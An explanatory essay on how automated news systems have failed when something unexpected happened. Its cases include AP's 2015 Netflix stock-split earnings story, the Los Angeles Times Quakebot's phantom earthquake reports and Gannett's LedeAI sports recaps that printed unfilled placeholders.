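# What Errors in Automated News Stories Show About How AI Handles Unexpected Events

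## How automated news stories are made and what counts as a surprise

In automated newswriting, software produces news text from data or documents, with little or no human writing for each story. Andreas Graefe's *Guide to Automated Journalism* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2016) traces the practice back almost half a century to weather forecasting, where one early program built its forecasts from about eighty prewritten phrases. Financial news services such as Bloomberg and Thomson Reuters have also long used it. General newsrooms followed in the early 2010s. The Los Angeles Times generated short reports on earthquakes and homicides, Forbes generated previews of company earnings, and the Associated Press (AP) began automating its earnings stories in July 2014. Since 2023, newsrooms have also used language models, which learn from large collections of text and can write about almost any subject.

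Most of the older systems cover events that come in a standard form, such as quarterly results, match scores or seismic readings, but news is often a departure from that form. A newsroom that automates a kind of story has to decide in advance what can happen in it, and sooner or later something unanticipated happens. An event is unanticipated if the designers provided no field, rule or phrase for it or, in the case of a language model, if the model's training did not cover it. The stories published about such events, and the corrections that sometimes followed, are a public record of how AI systems handle events their makers did not plan for.

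### From data feed to published story

In July 2026 the Associated Press (2026) published a short story on Netflix's second-quarter results. Profit was $3.4 billion, or 80 cents a share, one cent above the average estimate of 12 analysts. Revenue was $12.56 billion, while analysts had expected $12.57 billion. The story then gave the company's own forecasts in two sentences and ended with a footer crediting the text to Automated Insights, a software company, and the data to Zacks Investment Research. AP's story on Apple's results of January 2015, which Graefe reprints in full, has the same footer and nearly the same order, and some of its sentences are almost identical to the Netflix ones apart from the names and numbers.

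The software generates stories from a data feed, which is a stream of structured records. An earnings record has fixed fields for net income, profit per share, revenue, analysts' average estimates and the company's forecast. The software collects the record, picks out the notable facts, ranks them by importance, arranges them by rules and passes the result to the newsroom's publishing system. People write the rules beforehand, and they have to include things no reporter would think to mention. In Graefe's example, a baseball program needs a rule that the team with the most runs wins, regardless of the number of hits.

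Researchers call the writing step natural language generation. In *Automated Content Production*, Diakopoulos (2019) divides it into document planning, microplanning and realisation. The Netflix story has traces of all three.

Document planning covers the choice of facts, their order and the angle. Programs for sports reports may choose among angles such as a heroic individual performance or a recovery from a slump, depending on the data. For earnings reports, the usual angle is whether the company beat expectations, which a program can determine by comparing two numbers. Netflix earned 80 cents a share against a forecast of 79 cents, so the results "topped" expectations. Revenue was $12.56 billion against a forecast of $12.57 billion, so it "did not meet" forecasts. The shortfall was less than a tenth of one per cent. A reporter would probably have called that in line with forecasts, but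 for a program to do so, somebody would have had to write a rule defining how close counts as "in line".

Microplanning is the choice of words. Netflix's results "topped" expectations where Apple's had "surpassed" them, and Netflix appears by name, then as "the Los Gatos, California-based company", then as "the internet video service". Realisation handles grammar, such as plurals and verb agreement. It seems to have handled house style here too, since the story has "12 analysts" mid-sentence and "Eleven analysts" at the start of a sentence.

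The simplest way to do all this is with a template, a text written in advance with gaps for data and rules for choosing between phrases. Diakopoulos compares it to Mad Libs, the party game in which players fill in the blanks in a story. Templates sometimes produce visible mistakes. AP's Netflix story opens with its dateline printed twice, and it gives the company's revenue forecast as "in the range of $12.86 billion", although that is a single figure. The phrase worked for Apple in 2015, when the company forecast $52 billion to $55 billion. The template probably assumes two figures, and Netflix supplied one. This mistake is harmless, but larger errors can arise in the same way.

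The finished text then goes either straight to readers or to an editor first. Reuters and Bloomberg send automated headlines to traders' terminals almost instantly, because a delay for human review would destroy their value. Diakopoulos found that finance was apparently the only field where automation of the whole process had taken hold. AP's earnings stories reach its wire more slowly, about five to ten minutes after the company's release and occasionally an hour after. Klackspark, a Swedish site for local football, publishes hundred-word match reports directly, and its reporters add to the interesting ones. Other programs only file a draft. For example, a staff member must approve stories by Quakebot, the Los Angeles Times's earthquake program, before they are published.

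### How a language model differs

A template system can produce only sentences that its designers provided for, which was a large part of its appeal. When Diakopoulos surveyed the field in 2019, systems that learned to write from examples made unpredictable errors, and one of the better experimental summarisers turned a report on a Formula One race into near nonsense. Today's language models write fluently without fixed fields or a list of permitted phrases. They generate text piece by piece, and each piece is a likely continuation of the instructions, the documents and the words so far.

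The difference between template systems and language models matters most when information is missing. If a feed lacks the revenue figure, a template system with a sensible filter drops the sentence about revenue or holds back the whole story. A language model doesn't fill in fixed fields, so it can write a fluent sentence about revenue anyway. The same freedom lets it report news that an earnings template has no place for. If a company's press release mentions in its ninth paragraph that the chief executive has resigned, a model can put that in the first sentence of its story.

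*Natural Language Generation* (2025), an overview of the field, still rates rules and templates as the most reliable method for standalone text because they do not hallucinate, or make things up. This is true in the narrow sense that a template adds no facts to those in the feed. The story will still be wrong if the feed is wrong or if one of the template's rules no longer fits the facts.

*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) tested three widely used tools, ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, on a reporting task based on 300 documents about TikTok litigation and policy in the United States. The tools characterised sources in ways the documents did not support and turned people's opinions into general statements. Most of the errors involved no made-up names or numbers, so an editor who checked only figures and the spelling of names would miss many of them. These were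 2025 tools, and current models may make such errors less often.

### Four kinds of surprise and three responses

"Unexpected" covers several situations, and a safeguard that works in one can be useless in another. The examples in this table are invented, and all concern earnings stories.

| Kind of surprise | Invented example | What the feed contains |
|---|---|---|
| An extreme value in a known field | A company that usually earns 80 cents a share reports $40. | The surprise itself, as a number |
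| An event that breaks an assumption | A company moves its year-end, its latest "quarter" lasts four months, and the story announces a leap in profit. | Correct numbers that no longer compare |
| An event with no field | Police arrest the chief executive an hour before the results come out. | No trace of the event |
| A report of something that never happened | A data supplier's test record goes live, and a story gives the results of a company that released none. | A complete and ordinary-looking record |

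An extreme value is the easiest surprise to catch because a range check, a rule that stops values outside preset limits, needs only the number. But the check can't determine whether the number is wrong or correct but unusual, so a person has to look into it. A figure of $40 a share might be a typing error, or the company might have sold its largest subsidiary.

A range check may not catch the problem with the four-month quarter, since each figure is accurate and the rise in profit is modest enough to be believable. The error comes from an assumption nobody thought to write down, that all quarters are the same length. Graefe concluded in *Potentials*, a chapter of his Tow Center guide, that designers need to foresee unusual events. His example was a 2015 AP story on Netflix in which the software reported a stock split as a collapse in the share price.

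No check on the feed could detect the arrest. Diakopoulos gives a similar example, in which a stadium's rafters collapse during a football match and the match report could still give the right score and scorers. A false record is a different problem because it may pass every test of form and size, and then only a second source can expose it. Quakebot had only one source when it reported California earthquakes that had not happened. Real cases can also combine these features. For example, a test record might contain an absurd profit, which a range check would catch by luck.

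The software may flag a surprising case, which means signalling that it is unusual or uncertain instead of treating it as routine. Klackspark's software alerts reporters to remarkable events in the lower leagues, and when a girl scored ten goals in one match, a reporter telephoned her and wrote one of the site's most-read articles of the week. Flagging often leads to deferral, which means passing the case to a person or another system, or leaving it until later. The Norwegian News Agency worried a lot about odd matches and decided not to publish automated stories about matches with an exceptional feature. As Diakopoulos points out, a person still has to recognise the feature as exceptional.

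Automated news systems omit unexpected events by default. The resulting story is accurate but leaves out the most important fact, as an earnings story would if it didn't mention that the chief executive had been arrested that day. Nothing in the text gives readers a reason to doubt the story.

Confabulation is a fluent false statement that fills a gap in a system's data or knowledge. People usually apply the word to language models, which confabulate readily, but a template can produce something very similar. In the example of the changed year-end, the feed doesn't include the length of the quarter, but a rule still generates a claim that profit jumped. The phantom company's results are also false, but there the software passed on the data it received, so improving how it writes would not prevent the error.

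### How often automated stories contain errors

AP's figures are the best known. Its reporters and editors used to write about 300 earnings stories a quarter. By January 2015, software was producing more than 3,000 a quarter, and AP expected that to reach 4,700 by the end of the year, according to the Tow Center's *Limitations*, another chapter of the guide. Lou Ferrara, a former managing editor at AP, told Graefe that the error rate in these stories had fallen from about 7% to about 1%, mostly because the software did not make typing errors or transpose digits.

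That is a sevenfold fall in the error rate and a tenfold rise in output. If the estimates are right and each faulty story contained one error, AP published about 21 faulty stories a quarter before automation and about 30 after it, and would publish 47 at the output it expected. Any one story was much less likely to contain an error, but the total number of published errors probably rose. The percentages are an executive's estimate and can cover only the errors that somebody noticed.

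The kinds of errors changed too. In an interview excerpted by Talking Biz News, AP's assistant business editor Philana Patterson said testing had turned up "a fair number of errors", which AP and its two suppliers then worked to prevent. After that, she said, almost all the mistakes came from a number that someone had entered wrongly at the start. Ferrara also blamed the source data. Graefe found that a web search for corrections to Automated Insights stories returned thousands of examples, the great majority of them minor, such as the wrong home city for a company or the wrong end date for its quarter. A faulty rule can cause the same error in every story that uses it until engineers fix it, and the fix then applies to every later story.

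AP had more trouble with its feed when it turned to lower-division college sport in 2015, and the project proved more complicated than it had expected. Coaches often enter the statistics themselves, without strict verification.

For a research project on the 2016 American presidential election, PollyVote, a site that combines election forecasts from many sources, worked with the German company AX Semantics to turn its data into news. Between April and November 2016, PollyVote published 21,928 automated texts in English and German, according to Graefe's *Computational Campaign Coverage* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2017). Nobody checked the texts before publication. When Graefe's team or a visitor noticed an error, the team fixed the program but left the published text unchanged. The team did not measure the error rate but expected it to be high, especially in the early months.

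The most common errors came from the source data. PollyVote collected its figures automatically from a range of websites, which could be offline or have changed their layout. Sometimes a filter for missing data then correctly stopped the text. In other cases the program kept publishing texts with errors until someone found the cause, which could be in the raw data, the transfer between the two partners or the rules.

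A text about a single poll drew on one row of data and was easy to automate. Comparing that poll with earlier polls, past elections or other forecasts required figures from several places, and each added comparison introduced new errors. By the end, the system held nearly 1,000 sentences and 442 rules connecting data to text.

Bad data caused only some of the difficulty. The team also needed a rule for when a lead in the polls is large. It analysed newspaper coverage and surveyed experts to find one, but the rule could not account for context. Graefe notes that a four-point lead for Hillary Clinton a week before the election would have been normal, while the same lead for Donald Trump would have been big news. A program that treats the two leads alike misses the surprise without making an error that anyone would correct.

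Error counts are likely to overstate the share of errors caused by bad data and understate the share caused by omission. People can find and trace a wrong figure because it conflicts with a company's press release or a pollster's website, but a missing fact doesn't conflict with anything in the record. This is a reason for caution about the agreement between AP and PollyVote that source data cause most errors.

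Published corrections are an even more selective record. The best evidence for this comes from stories written by people. Scott Maier, a journalism professor at the University of Oregon, collected 3,600 stories from ten American newspapers and asked a main source of each one whether it was accurate. About 69% replied. As Slate reported in 2007, they identified 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories, roughly half of those for which Maier had an answer. The newspapers had corrected 23 of the stories. Most errors were small, and Maier took the sources' word for them, so the true total may be lower, but no plausible adjustment would close the gap between the number of stories with errors and the number corrected.

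Of Maier's respondents, 130 said they had asked for a correction, and four corrections resulted. Maier (2009), in *Our process for online corrections needs serious correcting*, wrote that 97% of reported errors went uncorrected, although most American editors and reporters believe a correction "always" follows when someone detects a mistake. The number of corrections can also rise because a newspaper has become more careful. The New York Times averaged one correction a day in 1982 and nine in 2004, an increase that Slate's writer attributed to the paper's efforts to solicit complaints.

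Automated stories probably fare no better. Many exist because software made it cheap to cover small companies and minor matches, and when a story has only a handful of readers, few people are likely to notice its errors. The errors that became public tend to be ones anyone could check, in stories about a famous company or an alarming event. These cases are useful for understanding how the systems fail, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often.

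It may not even be clear which errors a language model made. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), researchers ran an AI detector on 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. The detector classed about 9% as partly or wholly AI-generated, and those articles were 8.2 times as likely as the rest to contain hallucinated claims. The researchers examined 200 of the flagged articles by hand and found that 94% of the publishers had not disclosed any use of AI.

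## False alarms in the data: the Los Angeles Times earthquake stories

Quakebot, the Los Angeles Times program that writes earthquake stories automatically, produced some of the best-documented false alarms in automated news. In May 2015 the newspaper published Quakebot stories about three California earthquakes that never occurred, and in June 2017 it published one about an earthquake that had struck 92 years earlier. The errors came from alerts issued by the US Geological Survey (USGS), the federal agency that monitors earthquakes.

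### From alert to draft

Ken Schwencke, a journalist and programmer at the Times, began work on Quakebot in 2011, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *How an algorithm helped the LAT scoop Monday's quake* (2014). Quakebot gets its data from the USGS Earthquake Notification Service, which emails alerts to subscribers. The program checks the magnitude and location in each alert against preset thresholds for newsworthiness. If the earthquake qualifies, the program puts the details into a template and saves the story as a draft in the newspaper's publishing system. An editor can then check the draft and publish it with one click.

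On 17 March 2014 the whole process took about three minutes. An earthquake woke Schwencke at 6:25 a.m., and the draft was ready when he reached his computer. The text, which Slate (2014) reprinted, gave the magnitude as 4.7 and listed the time, the depth and the distance to several places, including Sacramento, 348 miles away. By noon, reporters and editors had updated the story 71 times, and the reported magnitude had fallen to 4.4. Schwencke knew the earthquake was real because he had felt it, but Quakebot relied only on USGS data. He told Slate that it sometimes wrote up a false alert or a glitch in the agency's system.

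The USGS alerts are themselves largely automatic. Computers work out an earthquake's location and size from the waves that reach a network of sensors. If the result meets certain quality standards, it goes to the website and to email subscribers before a seismologist has reviewed it, and the emails carry a warning to that effect. *Errata for Latest Earthquakes*, the USGS's public list of serious mistakes, explains that faster alerts are more likely to be wrong. An editor at the Times could therefore be the first person to examine an alert before the public read about it.

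### Three phantom earthquakes in May 2015

Just after midnight, Pacific time, on 29 May 2015, a magnitude 6.7 earthquake struck off Alaska. When its waves reached northern California, the detection software there registered them as local earthquakes, including one of magnitude 5.1 near Lewiston. About 28 hours later, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake more than 660 kilometres beneath the sea off Japan produced two more false alerts, of about magnitude 5.5 near Ukiah and about 4.8 near San Simeon. Waves from very deep earthquakes arrive abruptly even at a great distance, so they resemble waves from a small earthquake nearby. The USGS also lists earlier phantom earthquakes in California in 2012, after large earthquakes in Mexico and the Sea of Okhotsk.

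Quakebot wrote a story about each of the three, and the Times published them all. According to Graefe's Tow Center guide, the editor trusted the program and did not check whether the information was correct.

Twitter offered a way to check the earthquake reports. A USGS account, @USGSted, published the number of tweets per minute containing the word "earthquake" in several languages. The figure was zero for the false alarms and 56 for the real earthquake off Japan. This comparison slightly overstates how well the check worked, because the Japanese earthquake was far larger and the false ones supposedly struck rural areas while most people were asleep. But earthquakes of magnitude 4.8 to 5.5 can cause local damage, so somebody should have noticed them if they had been real. When a magnitude 6.0 earthquake hit the Napa Valley in August 2014, the first tweets came minutes before the official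 alerts.

Another clue on the USGS website was a very large earthquake elsewhere. The Pacific Northwest Seismic Network's *Why earthquakes disappear* describes how a seismologist on duty in the neighbouring region used it. That network's software had also produced phantom earthquakes, but it released automatic results only if their uncertainty was fairly small. It held the others for review and sent the seismologist messages marked "DUBIOUS". Several strong local earthquakes in quick succession are rare, so the seismologist suspected a distant one, opened the USGS website and saw a large red dot in Alaska. One small earthquake in Washington State had passed the filter, and the seismograms showed that it was real.

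The false Californian earthquakes appeared on the USGS website at first, so looking them up immediately would not have shown that they were not real. A seismologist cancelled the Lewiston report within 15 minutes, but a software fault stopped the cancellations from reaching email subscribers, including any newsroom that relied on the emails as Quakebot did. In KTVU's *USGS systems accidentally send alerts on 'phantom quakes'*, Lind Gee, the seismologist on duty, said the agency's fast alerts help emergency services save lives, "but the cost of that is sometimes we're wrong."

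### An alert from 1925, dated 2025

On 21 June 2017, researchers at the California Institute of Technology were correcting the recorded location of a magnitude 6.8 earthquake that struck Santa Barbara on 29 June 1925 and killed 13 people. The USGS notification software misread the year on the revised record as 2025 and emailed an alert at 4:49 p.m. The Times had a story on its website by 4:52.

The clearest sign of a mistake was the earthquake's date, which was eight years in the future. A rule comparing that date with the current time would have stopped the story. An editor might not have seen the year in the draft, though. Quakebot's 2014 story gave only the weekday and the time, and if the template still worked that way in 2017, the draft left out the year.

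The earthquake also never appeared on the USGS website, according to an Associated Press story that CBS News published as *USGS Embarrassed By Fake Quake Report*. No one reported feeling it, either. AP noted that such reports usually come before the official alerts, and that millions of people would have felt an earthquake of that size. The Times later added to its story that people in Los Angeles would have felt the shaking before the emails arrived. Its staff could therefore have taken the lack of shaking in their building as evidence that the alert was false.

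Accounts differ on whether an editor saw the story before publication. According to a Washington Post report that appeared in the Anchorage Daily News as *A massive earthquake was reported in California on Wednesday — by mistake* (2017), the Times "automatically published" it. Gizmodo's *Robot Journalist Accidentally Reports on Earthquake from 1925* gives the same account. But a spokesperson for the newspaper told iMediaEthics, a site that covers journalism ethics, that an editor reviews every Quakebot post before publication. The spokesperson was describing the usual practice and did not say who did what that afternoon.

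The conflict might exist because the Times handled stories about large and small earthquakes differently. In Business Insider's *How An LA Times Reporter Got An Algorithm To Write Articles*, Schwencke said a story about a magnitude 6.0 earthquake in Los Angeles would go live automatically, while stories about smaller ones went to the copy desk. If that rule still applied in 2017 and extended to Santa Barbara, the 6.8 story would have gone live without an editor seeing it. This is a guess, but such a rule would remove human review from the rarest and most alarming stories. If an editor did see the draft, review failed again, two years after the first false alarms.

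The Times corrected the story quickly. Its log of changes, which iMediaEthics reproduced, shows the story marked as erroneous at 4:55 p.m., although *Twitter, newsrooms quiver over false alarm about massive Calif. quake*, an early AP report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, put the retraction 20 minutes after publication. The USGS announced the mistake on Twitter shortly after the alert but took about an hour to correct it by email. The agency later told iMediaEthics that it had begun requiring a person to confirm such alerts.

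Newsrooms across the United States received the same email. The BBC's *California earthquake alarm sounded* reports that, because of the date, few reacted directly. Their working methods probably helped too. AP explained that reporters often start their coverage from these emails, and the Post described reporters searching for information about the earthquake and finding none. A journalist who looked for even a few minutes would have found people asking whether anyone had felt a quake, and then the agency's denial.

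### How much silence should count

Bayes's rule gives a way to work out how far the lack of reports should have changed an editor's mind. It says how to revise a belief when new evidence arrives, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the earthquake is real ÷ chance of the evidence if it is not)

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose nine out of ten USGS alerts about a large earthquake near a city are real, so the odds are 9 to 1 in favour. An editor spends five minutes looking for people who felt the earthquake and finds none. If the earthquake is real, the chance of finding nobody might be 0.1%, to allow for a failed search or a dead phone network. If the alert is false, the chance might be 95%, since hoaxes and passing lorries occasionally produce reports. Finding nobody therefore multiplies the odds by 0.001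 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.00105. The new odds are about 0.0095 to 1, so the probability that the earthquake is real has fallen from 90% to just under 1%.

The table also shows the result when the editor does find reports, and adds two other cases. In the second row, the editor starts out more sceptical. The third row is for a small earthquake far offshore, where the editor has a 90% chance of finding no reports even if the earthquake is real.

 

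| Alert (illustrative numbers) | Belief before checking | If nobody reports shaking | If people report shaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large earthquake near a city | 90% | 0.9% | 99.4% |
| The same alert, sceptical editor | 50% | 0.1% | 95% |
| Small earthquake far offshore | 90% | 89.5% | 94.7% |

The check settles the matter for the large earthquake from either starting point, but for the small one, silence is almost no evidence. USGS research shows the same limit. *Twitter earthquake detection* reports that a detector using only tweets found 48 earthquakes in five months, with two false triggers, while the agency's catalogue listed 5,175. The detector missed more than 99% of the earthquakes, most of which few people would have felt.

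The small-earthquake problem came up in March 2026, when the USGS system issued several false alerts in northern California, with magnitudes from 3.2 to 3.8. SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026) reported that one was for an earthquake 53 miles offshore. The Sacramento Bee's CA Earthquake Bot, which also uses templates, published stories about the false earthquakes. The USGS soon removed its records, but SFist's *Sacramento Bee's AI-Generated Earthquake and Wildfire News Needs Some Work* (2026) found the stories still online days later, linking to deleted USGS pages. Looking for witnesses would have helped little here. A program that rechecked whether each record still existed would have caught the errors, though only after publication.

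Graefe suggested that Quakebot could count tweets from the area and publish automatically above a certain number. But the 2017 alert itself set off dozens of automated tweets, along with messages from people worried about California, so a simple count could have risen without anyone feeling an earthquake. The USGS detector reduced this problem by ignoring tweets with links or more than seven words, IBTimes UK reported, on the reasoning that people in the middle of an earthquake don't write long messages.

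### True surprises look the same

A newsroom might instead program its software to hold back reports of earthquakes that seem too unlikely. This rule would have blocked the 2017 alert, since a real earthquake of that size would have been among the largest ever recorded in California. But it would also block a true report of a record earthquake, which is the report readers most need. Chatbots make a similar mistake when they reject true news because it sounds implausible.

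A false earthquake report can closely resemble a real one. One USGS entry lists the largest of the 2015 phantom earthquakes as magnitude 5.6 near Brooktrails, a community just outside Willits in Mendocino County. On 24 June 2026, a real magnitude 5.6 earthquake struck the Willits area. It was the area's strongest since 1940, according to an AP story in the Daily Journal of Commerce, *5.6 quake shakes Northern California* (2026), and people felt it as far away as Fort Bragg. A template would produce nearly the same story from both records, and any rule that used magnitude and location to block the false report would also have blocked the real one.

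The USGS has found that stricter quality standards stop it from releasing information about real earthquakes. Its retractions can also be wrong. In August 2011, an analyst accidentally deleted the record of a real magnitude 3.5 earthquake near San Leandro, and subscribers received a message retracting it. The agency restored the record on its website, but the email system sent updates only when the magnitude changed significantly, so subscribers never received a correction.

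Rejecting an impossible record is much safer than rejecting an improbable one. A rule against future dates would have stopped the 2017 story without suppressing any real earthquake, but it would not have helped in 2015, when the dates were right. To check an improbable alert, the newsroom needs evidence that would differ depending on whether the earthquake happened, from a source that does not have the same faults as the alert's source.

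Sources that agree may not be independent. On 4 December 2025 ShakeAlert, the USGS early warning system, sent phones a warning of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada that had not happened. The system needs data from at least four sensors to issue an alert, according to FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025), and this time it had five. The USGS (2026) later found that one communications failure had caused false readings from three of them. A fourth had a broken seismometer, and the fifth had picked up local noise. Requiring four sensors gave less protection than it seemed to, because one fault could cause false readings from three.

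Reports from people who feel the ground shake do not depend on USGS sensors or the agency's email system, and they come quickly. In USGS research, tweets could locate an earthquake 20 seconds to two minutes after it began, often before an official alert goes out. For a large earthquake near a city, an editor who waited for a few first-hand reports would therefore lose little of the speed that Quakebot was built to provide.

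## Unusual events that break a template's assumptions

On 15 July 2015 the Associated Press published an automated story on Netflix's second-quarter results under the headline "Netflix earnings miss Wall Street forecasts", according to Fusion's *Did a robot reporter screw up the AP's Netflix earnings story?* The story later said that "Netflix shares have decreased 71% since the beginning of the year", a sentence quoted in Business Insider's *Humans*. In fact Netflix had beaten the forecasts, and its shares had more than doubled. Unlike the phantom earthquake stories, which repeated false alerts, the Netflix story was probably based entirely on real numbers. The errors arose because Netflix had just split each of its shares into seven.

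### How a doubling became a 71% fall

A stock split replaces each share with several smaller ones. After a seven-for-one split, someone who owned one $700 share owns seven $100 shares, with the same total value. Netflix closed at $702.60 on 14 July, as MarketWatch's *Netflix's Stock Now a Lot Cheaper After 7-for-1 Split Takes Effect* (2015) reported, and its seven-for-one split took effect the next morning. The shares closed that day at $98.13, according to a Bloomberg story reprinted in HomeTechnologyReview's *Netflix Sees Continued Subscriber Growth* (2015).

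To calculate the change since the start of the year, a program also needs the price at the end of 2014. PortfolioSavvy's *NETFLIX INC* lists $341.61, which is what a share cost at the time. Macrotrends' *Netflix* lists $48.80 for the same day because it divides the old prices by seven to make them comparable with the new ones. Both figures are correct. The percentage change is the later price divided by the earlier one, minus one.

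| Comparison | End of 2014 | 15 July 2015 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices as traded | $341.61 | $98.13 | −71.3% |
| Both prices per new share | $48.80 | $98.13 | +101.1% |
| Both prices per old share | $341.61 | $686.91 | +101.1% |

AP's software almost certainly made the calculation in the top row, because the result matches the published figure to the nearest percentage point. The second half of AP's sentence, about the S&P 500's rise, was right.

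The sentence was also grammatical, and its wording was standard. A year later, the Associated Press story *Netflix beats 2Q profit forecasts* included the sentence "Netflix shares have decreased 14 percent since the beginning of the year", and this time it was true. Only the number differed, so a reader could not have told from the text which sentence to believe.

The rule behind the sentence assumed that a share stays the same unit, which is true on almost every trading day. If Netflix had published its results a day earlier, the same rule would have correctly reported a rise of 106%. Netflix (2015) had announced the split on 23 June, along with the date on which trading at the new price would begin, so it did not surprise anyone who followed the company. The software's designers had not allowed for a split, and the results happened to come out just after the first day's trading in the new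 shares had closed.

A 71% fall in the best-performing stock of the S&P 500 is conspicuous, but other split ratios would have produced errors that are harder to notice. If each old share becomes *k* new ones and the value of an investment has grown by a factor of *g*, a rule that doesn't adjust for the split reports a change of *g*/*k* − 1. For Netflix, *g* was 2.011. The table shows what the rule would have reported at other split ratios.

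| Split | Reported change | True change |
|---|---|---|
| None | +101% | +101% |
| Three for two | +34% | +101% |
| Two for one | +0.5% | +101% |
| Three for one | −33% | +101% |
| Seven for one (the actual split) | −71% | +101% |
| Ten for one | −80% | +101% |

If the split had been two-for-one, AP would have reported that Netflix shares had barely moved all year. A range check could have caught the false report of a 71% fall, but it would have missed this error. The same kind of error can also make a company's shares seem to have done better than they did. Firms with a very low share price sometimes do a reverse split, which merges several shares into one. If a company's shares lose 60% of their value and it then merges every five into one, the rule produces a story saying that the price has doubled.

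### Good results reported as bad

Netflix earned $26.3 million in the quarter, or 6 cents per share after its seven-for-one stock split. AP compared this with a forecast of 32 cents, which analysts had probably made for the old shares. That forecast equals about 4.6 cents per new share, so Netflix had done better than expected. Other outlets gave the forecast as 4 cents, perhaps because they used a different survey of analysts.

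That comparison sets the angle of an earnings story, so the mismatch also determined the headline, which went to the Los Angeles Times, CNBC and other outlets that carried AP's story.

The split caused both errors, but they needed separate fixes. To correct the share price, a program has to divide the old price by seven. To correct the forecast, someone has to restate the analysts' estimates, and the program has to check whether this has been done. If it divides an estimate that the supplier has already restated, it creates the opposite error.

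Whose mistake this was is unclear. AP's Lou Ferrara told Fusion that evening that the source of the error was not yet known. Graefe, in his Tow Center guide, blamed the algorithm, which he wrote "failed to realize" that the stock had split. Talking Biz News blamed the data that Automated Insights' program had collected, and quoted the journalist Celeste Lecompte's advice that "your data have to be bulletproof". The two explanations differ mainly over whose job it was to adjust for the split. People did pay $341.61 in December 2014, so that price counts as bad data only if the supplier had promised adjusted prices.

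Ferrara also argued that if the software had pulled in the wrong numbers, it would be "no different than when a human makes an error." AP's technology writer Michael Liedtke covered the same results and dated the split a week too early, which AP corrected in Liedtke's *Correction*. But Liedtke understood what a split does, so his error didn't reverse the meaning of the news as the software's did. In his corrected story, Netflix's earnings beat forecasts by two cents a share, its stock had more than doubled during the year, and the price rose almost 10% in trading after the results. That rise was a clue that the software's story was wrong, since investors seldom react that way to a company that has earned less than a fifth of what they expected.

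### How AP's stories handled later splits

Netflix split its stock again on 17 November 2025, this time ten for one, according to TickerLeague. The last automated story before the split, the Associated Press' *Netflix* (2025), reported a profit of $5.87 a share against a forecast of $6.89. The first after the split, the Associated Press' *Netflix* (2026), reported 56 cents against a forecast of 55 cents. Both figures in the later story were for post-split shares, so the comparison was sound. The Associated Press (2024) also used the same share basis for both figures in an automated story on Nvidia, the chip company, after its ten-for-one split of June 2024, comparing adjusted earnings of 68 cents a share with a forecast of 64 cents.

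These were easier tests than the one in 2015. Netflix and Nvidia each reported at least about two months after splitting their stock, so analysts and data suppliers had plenty of time to restate their figures. Neither case shows how the software would perform if a company split its stock and published its results on the same day.

The January 2026 story also had no sentence about the share price. This was not a response to the 2025 split, because AP had left that sentence out by October 2023, when an automated Associated Press story on Netflix ended with the revenue forecast. Whatever the reason, leaving it out removes a risk of error. The template also does not compare profit per share with the previous quarter's. Without an adjustment for the split, that comparison would have shown a fall of 90% instead of about 5%. As with PollyVote's election texts, each added comparison is another chance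 of error, because it assumes that its two numbers measure the same thing.

### Placeholders in print

In August 2023 Gannett, the largest newspaper company in the United States, started publishing automated reports on high school sport using software from a small company called LedeAI. LedeAI's co-founder, Jay Allred, explained the process in *The Story Behind Gannett's AI Debacle*, a radio interview with On the Media. The program took results from ScoreStream, a service whose scores often come from fans. It sorted each game into a scenario, such as a blowout or a fourth-quarter comeback, and put the details into a template written for that scenario. Allred said that a person had written every word and comma and that two more people had checked them.

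One of the reports, on a boys' soccer match, appeared in the Columbus Dispatch in Ohio. It named the two schools, Worthington Christian and Westerville North, and gave the score as 2–1, but the program had failed to fill in the teams' mascots. CNN's *Gannett to pause AI experiment after botched high school sports articles* reported that the Dispatch printed the program's labels instead, WINNING_TEAM_MASCOT and LOSING_TEAM_MASCOT, each inside double square brackets.

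Allred blamed bugs in custom code that LedeAI had rushed to write for Gannett before the launch. The same code made some stories open with two paragraphs that gave the same facts in slightly different words.

Readers mocked the style at least as much. One report described a game as a "close encounter of the athletic kind". Bend Bulletin's *Gannett halts AI-written sports recaps after readers mocked the stories* (2023) gives other examples, including a scoreboard that "was in hibernation in the fourth quarter" and a team that "shifted into victory gear". Many reports used the same expressions, and some repeated the game's date several times within a few paragraphs.

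The phrases were not caused by bugs. The interviewer, Micah Loewinger, searched Richland Source, the Ohio news site where Allred's team first used the software, and found more than 140 articles from that year with "close encounters of the athletic kind" or a similar phrase. Allred agreed that a person had written the phrase and that it had been in the code for years. LedeAI had deleted it by the time of the interview. A person checking the template would see the joke only once, when it is tolerable, but it becomes ridiculous when the same rule prints it after every close game.

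Gannett paused the project in all its local markets, and Allred called the pause indefinite. The Dispatch added a note to several of its stories saying that it had updated them "to correct errors in coding, programming or style", wording broad enough to cover most kinds of error.

### Visible and silent failures

The soccer report looked much worse than the Netflix story but did less harm. It still included the schools and the score, and anyone who read its first sentence could see what was missing. The Netflix story had no visible defect, and an investor who believed it would have been badly misinformed.

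The difference also matters for testing. A program can search every finished story for square brackets and hold back any that have them. But neither a text search nor a check that every field contained a number would have found the Netflix error. Allred told On the Media that LedeAI's standard content was accurate as long as the data were accurate. The Netflix story is a counterexample, because both share prices were accurate but the sentence made from them was false.

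Whether a missing value causes a visible error depends on how the programmers chose to handle gaps. LedeAI's brackets exposed the missing mascot, but a default value would have hidden the problem. If the program had inserted a common mascot, such as Wildcats, whenever it could not find the right one, the sentence would have read smoothly and usually been false. Similarly, an earnings program that treats a missing forecast as zero would report that every profitable company without a forecast had beaten expectations.

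Someone also has to notice a visible error. The Dispatch published the placeholders, and the article became notorious only when people shared it on social media. Netflix's fame helped expose the Netflix error as well. Many people were reading about the company that evening, and Business Insider and Fusion both credited the same Twitter user with pointing out the mistake. The same error in a story about a small company after a reverse split could easily have stayed online.

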